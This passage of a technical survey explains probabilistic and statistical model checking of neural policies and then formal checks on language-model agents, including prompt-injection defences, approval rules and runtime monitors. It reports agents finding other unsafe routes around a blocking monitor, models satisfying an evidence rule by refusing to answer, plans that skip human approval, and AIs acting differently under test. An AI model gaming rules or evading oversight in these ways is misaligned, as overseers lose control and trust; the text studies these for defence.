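Holding more often does not make the robot safer here unless it always holds. If it holds 90% of the time, it still crashes with probability 4%, only later. If it always holds, it never crashes, but the first equation becomes x = x, which is true for every number. Checkers therefore begin with a graph search for states that cannot reach the target and set those states' probabilities to zero. The equations then have exactly one solution.

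Probabilities can also replace the fairness assumption that the robot needed earlier. If `go` never led to a crash, the robot would deliver with probability 1. CTL's `AF delivered` would still be false, because the run in which the robot holds forever remains possible even though its probability is zero.

According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, PCTL checking takes time linear in the length of the formula and polynomial in the number of states. Solving the equations by elimination takes roughly n³ steps for n states, or years of computing for a million states, so tools usually start from a rough solution and improve it repeatedly.

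PCTL checking takes polynomial time even when the policy is not fixed and the checker must find the worst one. Fixing the policy makes more of a difference for LTL. It leaves a Markov chain to check, which reduces the time from doubly to singly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Running the network in every state

Gross and Spieker (2024) build such chains for neural policies in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their tool starts at the initial state, runs the network there, follows every action the network gives a probability above zero, and repeats this in each new state. Like Bak and Tran's search, it runs the network but never analyses the weights.

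One test used a version of the game Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The policy had two layers of 1,024 units, and the chain had 40,960 states. The check took 1,313 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the chain. Without the policy, the same environment took 0.4 seconds, because the tool had no network to run.

An earlier method replaced each random policy with one that always takes the most probable action. In Crazy Climber, this simplified policy never collides, while the real one eventually collides with probability 1. A small chance of a bad action at each step can add up to certainty over an unlimited run, so a proof about the simplified policy may not apply to the real one.

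The method requires a finite list of states and a policy without memory.

### Bounds for groups of states

When states are real numbers, no tool can run the network on every state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups the states into polyhedra (regions with flat sides) and computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. In its model, only the policy behaves randomly.

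For each region, a mixed-integer program finds the lowest and highest score the network can give each action. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. If the score for accelerating lies between 0 and 1 and the score for braking between 1 and 2, the policy accelerates with a probability between e⁰/(e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.12 and e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5.

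The result is a small system in which each step has a range of probabilities. The checker works backwards from the last step, assuming the worst case within each range. This gives an upper bound for every state in the region.

Large regions can make the bound useless. For example, a car might accelerate with probability up to 0.9 when it is far from the car ahead, but at most 0.1 when it is close. Accelerating is harmless at a distance but causes a crash with probability 0.5 close up, and braking is always safe. If one region contains both situations, the checker has to multiply 0.9 by 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.45 on the crash probability. Splitting the region into far and close lowers the bound to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Bacci and Parker's tool samples the network at 1,000 points to decide where to split, and keeps splitting until the range of probabilities in each region is narrow enough.

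They tested policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In one task a paddle must keep a ball bouncing, in another a car must not run into the car ahead, and in the third a pendulum must stay near upright. The regions were boxes, octagons (which also have diagonal sides) or more general shapes. These are some of the results:

| Task | Steps | Regions | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
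| Ball, narrow range of starting speeds | 20 | boxes | 0 | 1 min |
| Ball, wide range | 20 | boxes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball, wide range | 20 | octagons | 0 | 33 min |
| Car | 7 | boxes, coarse | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Car | 7 | octagons, finer | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes, coarse | 0.057 | 69 min |

A bound of 0 proves that the ball keeps bouncing for 20 steps. The bound of 0.031 for the car means that its probability of crashing is at most 0.031 and could be zero. The horizons were typically the longest the tool could handle in three hours, and are about as short as those for recurrent policies.

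### A certificate that falls on average

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, prove probabilities without a time limit. As with other trained certificates, a learner proposes a function V of the state and a verifier checks it. To prove that the system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least ρ, V has to be positive and meet three conditions:

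- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Until the run reaches the goal or V reaches that level, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step.

For the robot and ρ = 0.95, the unsafe level is 20. We can set V to 1 at `wait`, 0.3 at `cross`, 0.1 at `delivered` and 20 at `crash`. The average of V after one step from `wait` is 0.69 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.98, and from `cross` it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Each average is 0.02 lower than V at the current state, so the robot delivers without a crash with probability at least 95% (the exact probability is 96%).

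The proof works because a positive quantity that starts at 1 and falls on average can reach 20 with probability at most 1/20. If the probability were higher, the quantity's average would exceed 1. The quantity also cannot keep falling forever, so the run must end.

Proving a probability of 99.9999% requires V to rise from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe states. The verifier checks V on a grid and uses a limit on its steepness to cover the points in between, so a function this steep needs an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise to 13.8, and compute tighter limits on steepness. On four tasks with two state variables, the tool proved 99.9999% in 42 to 175 seconds on average. Without the two improvements, it proved at most 99.9% on one task and 80% on two others, and it failed on the fourth.

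However, the learner may change the policy while it searches for a certificate, so the proof may apply to a different policy from the original. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that existing neural policies often cannot guarantee high probabilities, which leads people to retrain them and try again.

### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Statistical model checking simulates a finite number of runs and tests whether they provide statistical evidence for or against the specification (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*). It uses no equations or certificates. Mazouni and colleagues report a version for neural policies, in which the simulator runs the network to get each action. This version requires an executable model of the environment but no access to the network's weights.

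Let p be the true probability of failure and q the share of N independent runs that fail. We want N to be large enough that q is within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ.

1. For any s > 0, q exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e^(sN(q − p)) is at least e^(sNε). A positive quantity reaches a level L with probability at most its average divided by L.
2. The runs are independent, so the average of e^(sN(q − p)) is a product of N equal factors, one per run. For outcomes of 0 or 1, each factor is at most e^(s²/8).
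3. The probability is therefore at most e^(N(s²/8 − sε)). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²).
4. The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so the total probability of a bad estimate is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). This is at most δ if

`N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

For an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of being wrong, N must be at least ln(40)/0.0002 = 18,444.4, which means 18,445 runs.

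The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) compares this to opinion polls, whose precision depends on sample size, not population size. The pole-balancing policy has 2¹²⁸ states, but 18,445 runs of 500 steps take about 3.5 billion multiplications in the network, which a computer can do in seconds.

The formula also overestimates the number of runs needed. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible number of failures. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

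Sampling has no special difficulty with recurrent policies, even though they are hard to unroll. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how often such policies break a rule, with a stated error and confidence. For navigation, the estimates were about 1% on a 4 × 4 grid and 13% on an 8 × 8 grid, and each took milliseconds.

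Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten tools that choose the number of runs for a given precision used a provably sound statistical method by default. If 100 runs contain no failure, for instance, a common textbook formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no margin of error.

Averages are even harder to estimate reliably by sampling. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, a very large value occurs with probability 1 in 1,000 and determines the average. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true average only 39% of the time. Most of the misses occurred because 500 runs have a 61% chance of never producing the large value.

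### Three million runs without a failure

An error of 0.01 is far too large when the policy must fail less than once in a million runs. By the formula above, estimating the failure rate to within one millionth would take 1.8 trillion runs.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes fewer runs. If the failure rate were p, N runs would all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.000001, this falls below 5% at N = 2,995,731, so about three million runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. In general, ruling out a failure rate of p at this confidence level takes about 3/p runs.

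*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for any number of failures. With one failure, the same conclusion requires about 4.7 million runs. The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.01 | 18,445 |
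| Estimate within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| Rate below 1 in 1,000, no failures seen | 2,995 |
| Rate below 1 in 1,000,000, no failures seen | 2,995,731 |

A policy can be safe in every sampled run and still fail in others. In Bak and Tran's simulations of aircraft with changing altitude, about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision. A sample of three million such encounters would have an 87% chance of containing no collision. A tester who saw none would correctly conclude that the rate is below one in a million, but would miss collisions that the backward search could find.

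### Endless runs and inaccurate simulators

A simulation has to stop at some point, which is a problem for rules without a time limit. One option is to cut every run at a maximum length, as *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* (2019) describes, but this tests a rule with a deadline instead of the original rule.

The alternative is to detect when a run has entered a set of states that it can never leave. This requires some knowledge of the chain, such as the smallest probability of any possible step. Suppose that probability is 0.01 and the robot has visited each of three states 1,000 times without leaving the set. If a given one of those states had a step out of the set, the chance of never taking it in 1,000 visits would be at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Budde and colleagues point out that storing the visited states may take as much memory as storing the whole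 system, which removes one of the main advantages of sampling.

Simulation also needs a probability for every choice in the environment. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues resolved open choices uniformly at random. The resulting estimate doesn't account for a customer or an attacker who always makes the worst choice, but a model checker can account for one.

The assumed probabilities may be wrong. If `go` actually leads to a crash with probability 0.04 instead of 0.02, and the robot retreats correspondingly less often, its overall crash probability is 7.7% instead of 4%. More runs of the old simulator would only estimate the 4% more precisely. Exact calculations and certificates also depend on the assumed probabilities, although *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to recover some of a certificate's guarantees after the system changes.

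### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling changes the simulator so that failures happen more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose a run fails exactly when a sensor breaks, which has probability one in a million. We can simulate 1,000 runs in which the sensor breaks half the time, and count each failure as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of a failure. About 500 runs fail, which gives an estimate of about one in a million, with a typical error of 3%. Ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to be this precise.

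This works only if the changed simulator produces all the important kinds of failure. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states the minimum condition that every failure possible in the original simulator must remain possible in the changed one. That isn't enough in practice. Suppose an unforeseen software fault also causes two failures per million runs. The 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be a third of the true rate. If the fault occurs in a run where the sensor works, that run counts as two failures, and the estimate jumps to 0.002. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

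*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to mix runs from the original and changed simulators. If a tenth of the runs come from the original, no run can count as more than ten runs, which makes it possible to prove a bound on the error. But failures that the changed simulator misses are still as rare in that tenth as they are in the original simulator.

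Long runs make it harder to find a good change to the sampling probabilities, because the change may have to differ from state to state. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, learn such changes from earlier simulations. On four systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary simulation and other forms of importance sampling.

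Importance splitting copies the runs that get closer to the rare event and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a crash requires the distance to another car to fall through six levels, and a run has a 10% chance of reaching each level from the one before. The checker simulates 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first level. It then starts 1,000 new runs from the states those 100 reached, and repeats this at each level. After about 6,000 short runs, it multiplies the six success rates to estimate the probability of a crash at about one in a million.

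To use importance splitting, the user needs a score that measures how close a state is to failure. In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), a higher score is supposed to mean a higher probability of the rare event. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) reports that efficiency depends strongly on where the levels are set. The runs also need enough randomness after each level, because copies that continue deterministically all end the same way.

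The better method depends on how the policy fails. According to *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), importance sampling tends to suit failures caused by a single sudden error, while failures in driving often build up over many steps. Its splitting method outperformed both ordinary simulation and importance sampling on several traffic rules. Splitting would gain little for a sudden sensor fault, because the run reaches failure without passing through intermediate levels.

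## Language-model agents: checking the plan instead of the model

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, sending money or disconnecting a computer from its network, and reads the results before continuing. This is a policy in a closed loop, so we could ask whether every run obeys a temporal rule. None of the exhaustive methods described so far can check this for current agents.

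Checking the model itself is hard partly because of its input. The pole-balancing policy reads four numbers, but an agent reads text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of only 1,000 tokens. For idealised transformers that read texts of any length, it is undecidable whether some input produces a given output. The networks are also far too large to check. The largest network in the verification competitions has 138 million parameters, whereas *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested agents using models with up to about a trillion.

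Even with a faster verifier, model checking would still require a model of the environment and a rule to check. The users of the water tank could draw one unit or none, but nobody has a list of everything a website, a mail server or a colleague might do next. And nobody can label states "harm" the way they can label them `overflow`. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal guarantees about an agent's plans at the level of whole tasks.

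Researchers have therefore looked for something smaller than the agent to check.

### A plan written as a program

Some agents write down their whole plan before they act. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses this to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. One language model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads emails and other untrusted text when the program calls it, for example to find an address in a message. Hidden instructions can then change a value in the program but not its steps. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, and a policy function allows or forbids each tool call just before it happens.

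Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a model checker that examines the program before any of it runs:

1. The tool turns the program into a transition system. Each tool call or assignment becomes a state, an `if` leads to two branches, and a loop may stop or continue after every round.
2. It labels the states with facts such as which tool the program is calling, which tools it has already called, and whether an argument is tainted, meaning that it may come from an untrusted source.
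3. The model checker nuXmv tests the system against rules in CTL.
4. If a rule fails, the tool describes the counterexample in plain language and asks the first model to repair the plan. It repeats this until the plan passes or the attempts run out.

One of their example plans reads the messages in a channel, asks the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message. The rule is `AG (send_message → recipient_trusted)`. The address came from the second model, so it is tainted, and nuXmv reports a path on which the program sends a message to a tainted recipient.

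The checker doesn't examine the network that wrote the plan, so the network's number of parameters doesn't affect how hard the check is. The plan is also much easier to check than an arbitrary program, because CaMeL's form of Python excludes unrestricted `while` loops and the translation treats both outcomes of every branch or loop condition as possible. With exact conditions and unrestricted loops, the problem would be undecidable, as it is for programs in general.

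Ignoring the conditions can cause false alarms. A program that goes through a list of ten emails and then finishes always stops, but in the model its loop may continue forever. The rule `AF done` therefore fails unless the model includes a fairness assumption.

### Seven rules for a security analyst

To test rules that concern whole plans, Nikolaou and colleagues used an agent that does the work of a junior analyst in a security operations centre, where staff respond to signs of computer attacks. Their safe plan has eight steps:

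- fetch the latest serious alert
- check the sender's reputation
- scan the attachments
- confirm which computer is affected
- open a ticket
- request approval from the incident response team
- isolate the computer from the network
- mark the incident as resolved

For each of seven rules, they changed this plan by hand so that it broke the rule:

| Rule | Formula | Unsafe variant |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the computer before isolating it | `A[¬isolate U confirmed]` | isolates first |
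| Get approval before strong action | `AG ((isolate ∨ block_ip ∨ disable_account) → approval_requested)` | never requests approval |
| Isolate the computer | `AF isolate` | never isolates it |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | `AG (open_ticket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate))` | leaves the ticket open |
| Don't isolate right after the scan | `AG (scan → AX ¬isolate)` | isolates in the next step |
| Open a ticket before strong action | `AG ((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request_approval) → ticket_opened)` | acts without a ticket |
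| Don't block an untrusted address | `AG (block_ip → ¬ip_tainted)` | blocks an address that a language model supplied |

The new tool rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected only the last. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL does not naturally express, and their simplified version checked only for tainted arguments. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often either tool would catch a real agent's mistakes.

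In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans. Some requests encouraged a bad plan, for instance with a claim that time was short and approval could be skipped. The new tool caught all four bad plans, and CaMeL caught none.

Checking the plan is computationally about as easy as model checking gets. A plan with eight steps and no branches has roughly ten states, not many more than the delivery robot had. If the plan has no loops, "eventually" means "before the plan ends".

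### What the plan's guarantee covers

If a plan passes, every path through it obeys the rules, including paths that depend on replies nobody has seen yet. This assumes that the translation is correct, that the trust labels are right, and, because the checker treats the tools as black boxes, that each tool does what its name suggests.

The rules may also be weaker than their descriptions. The second rule is meant to ensure human approval, but its formula only requires the plan to have requested it. The "safe" plan never uses the team's answer, so unless the tool stops the run when the team refuses, the agent isolates the computer anyway and the formula is still true.

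Some rules depend on facts that only become available when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file, so Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's checks running during execution. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, the new tool could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. Of 97 tasks, 22 failed under both the new tool and CaMeL because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. The two systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the other 75.

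They also let a language model extract rules from the user's request. It fills in fixed templates, and ordinary code turns these into CTL. For 85 of the 97 tasks, it identified exactly the actions with side effects that the task required. However, a template can lose part of the meaning. One user asked the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if any looked suspicious. The extracted rule was

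`AG (check_transactions → EF update_password)`

which means that changing the password remains possible after the check. A plan that changed the password only when nothing looked suspicious would satisfy it too.

### Every path through a workflow

Many agents choose each action only after seeing the last result, so they never write a complete plan. But developers often define the overall workflow in advance as a graph whose nodes are language-model calls, tools, decision points or human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks and checks them before the agent runs.

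Suppose money must never leave an account without human review. The checker deletes all human nodes from the graph and searches from the start. If it can still reach the payment tool, some path avoids the review. For rules about order, it searches pairs, each made of a graph node and an automaton state, as in the PDL check of the delivery robot. Both searches take time proportional to the size of the graph. Structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

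Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows for their benchmark, with 5 to 12 nodes each, and deliberately included typical mistakes. The tool found structural defects in five of them. In one, an email agent drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no step that sent them. In another, several agents brainstormed in a circle with no way to stop. Ten workflows had no human approval step, though some of these were low-risk and may not have needed one. The search also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed.

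This method does prove something about unseen runs, because it covers every path the graph allows. The proof no longer applies if the graph changes while the agent is running. It doesn't cover what a language model writes inside a node, and it depends on the tool recognising each node correctly. In one framework, the tool identifies human approvals by looking for the word "human" in a node's name, so an automatic step with that word in its name could pass as human review.

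A formula can also fail to enforce what it was meant to here. One of the policies, called "deploy approval", is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. It looks like LTL, but the tool reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval would pass.

### Scores for finished runs

Elkoussy and Perez check what an agent did. Their tool tests a recorded run against a weighted list of temporal rules and calculates the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the run satisfied. If three rules have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the run violates the second, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. The tool doesn't use a language model as a judge, so the same run always gets the same score.

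Seven models each completed 360 runs on tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. A model that followed the procedure more closely did not always get more answers right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but averaged only 0.74 for following the procedure, mostly because it made calls in the wrong order. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 for following the procedure but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs.

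Scoring finished runs doesn't prove that the next run will follow the rules, but the tool can also check each proposed call before it happens. A rule such as "never pay before approval" has bad prefixes, so a monitor can recognise the forbidden call and stop it. If the monitor always does this, no future run can break the rule, whatever the model does. This doesn't work for liveness rules, which have no bad prefixes.

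Some of the experiments used a milder setting, in which the tool blocked a call and gave a warning but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This raised the average score for five of the seven models, most of all for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, raised the score for four models and lowered it for three, since a terminated run can't complete its remaining steps.

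The scores can also serve as a training reward. A small model was trained with a reward based half on rule scores and half on correct answers and similarity to a reference run. Its share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, and its average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. But rewards can also teach a model to satisfy a rule in unintended ways. For example, one rule requires every file name, number or identifier in an answer to appear in some tool's output. An agent that refuses to answer satisfies this rule because it mentions none of them. When Elkoussy and Perez instructed models to answer only from evidence, most of the larger models' improvement on this rule came from refusals.

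### Predicting trouble from earlier runs

A monitor that acts only when a rule is about to break may act too late. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) try to predict violations from earlier runs. They describe each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Then they count how often recorded runs go from one combination of facts to another. If the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 visits to a state, the estimated probability of that step is about 17%. They also add one to the count of every physically possible step, so that steps no run has taken yet don't get probability zero.

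The result is a Markov chain, and a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of staying safe from each state. When this chance falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or warns it and asks it to reconsider. With GPT-4o-mini controlling a simulated household robot, the results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
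| Stop if chance of safety is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserve far more of the agent's usefulness than stopping it. But one run in seven was still unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so a warning at that setting doesn't help distinguish safe scenarios from unsafe ones.

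The method estimates how future runs will go and does not prove anything about a particular one. Even the estimate has no accuracy guarantee here, because Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs. They calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would need at least 185, and in some cases far more. More runs wouldn't help if the facts chosen for the state left out something important. If a robot is likely to forget the stove after an interruption, but the state doesn't record interruptions, the chain averages over runs with and without them and underestimates the danger after an interruption.

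Blocking unsafe actions may also do little to help agents complete tasks safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest certainty rating.

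### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much more than checked plans. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
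- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

These are the three things a model checker needs, except that the system being modeled is the world instead of the water tank. In the least ambitious version of the proposal, engineers write the world model by hand, as they already do for aircraft controllers. In the most ambitious version, the model is a proven simplification of the laws of physics.

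Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide enough confidence in an AI system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

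Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling proofs the only path to controllable general AI. No system can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, so people could let an untrusted AI write both a program and its safety proof, then check the proof by machine, as with the software libraries that Claude verified. Hardware would run only code with a valid proof. To make a biological weapon, for example, a terrorist would need to get past design software, data centres, DNA synthesisers and drones that all require proofs of safety.

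They don't expect to verify large language models directly, because their inner workings look too messy. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would rewrite these as ordinary code that can be verified. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small success with a network that learned to add numbers. A program extracted the network's method as Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Unlike addition, most of what people use language models for has no exact definition.

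### The dispute over the world model

The main objection is that a proof applies only to a mathematical description, and harm happens in the physical world. Before landing the Perseverance rover on Mars, NASA engineers used formal tools to rule out design errors in part of the landing computer, but that proof didn't cover the parachute, the terrain or a broken transistor. Critics also point out that no DNA synthesiser or drone comes with the kind of guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, although such a guarantee would be valuable even without advanced AI.

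DNA synthesis shows how hard it can be to build the world model. To prove that a synthesiser never makes anything harmful, one would have to predict what any DNA sequence does in a human body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since we don't know what much of our own genetic material does. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection from Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI will stick to its goals, except for imaginary designs that need far too much computing power. He adds that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant.

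Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies, one of which is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee accounts for model error, but it weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 94% for 60 steps, about the length of an aircraft encounter, and 0.005% for an agent that takes 10,000 actions. A 99% guarantee for that agent would require a model that is wrong at most about once in a million steps.

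They also argue that good world models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself have one. This inference seems hasty. An attacker needs only one working plan, which it can correct along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that could happen. The AI's model may also be encoded in its weights in a form that no verifier can use.

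People are part of the world too, and nobody has an accurate model of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, so that the proof covers every behaviour in some broad set. This worked for the water tank because the pump could prevent an overflow whatever the users did. But some user could misuse almost any useful answer from a chatbot, so nearly every chatbot fails if the set is broad. If the set is narrowed to avoid this, the proof no longer covers the users who cause harm.

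Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but the assumptions can still be false.

### The dispute over the specification

Even a perfect world model wouldn't define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the word is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They hope AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two proposed specifications differ. They also note that other approaches to AI safety usually require someone to specify what a system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to proofs.

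The approval rules above suggest that this difficulty affects even requirements much simpler than avoiding harm. In two tools, the formula for "get approval first" allowed actions that no human had approved. A verifier can't detect such a gap, because it checks only whether the formula holds, not whether the formula matches what people want.

Some valuable specifications avoid both problems. Tegmark and Omohundro list several goals that don't require a theory of human values, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known sequences is an ordinary software problem, but deciding whether a new sequence is harmful requires biological knowledge that nobody has. Many critics would support projects that only need the ordinary kind of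 check. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but argues that this doesn't replace work on making AI itself safe, and that systems built only from verified software couldn't compete with general AI.

### Where the programmes stand in 2026

The three parts of the proposal have advanced at very different speeds. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. AI has since made enormous progress on the proofs, as Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show. Proponents correctly predicted this progress when critics cited the rarity of formal proofs as evidence against the proposal.

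Specifications have advanced much less. Dantas and colleagues call them the bottleneck for agents. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, and Nikolaou and colleagues' templates make the task easier. But people still have to judge whether a formula matches what they meant, because a proof checker can't.

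World models remain the weakest part. The library proofs relied on an exact model of a processor, and the plan checks relied on a list of tools and the order of calls, both of which describe closed systems that people designed. For an agent that deals with strangers, markets or living cells, nobody has a model accurate enough to support the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want for the most dangerous systems.
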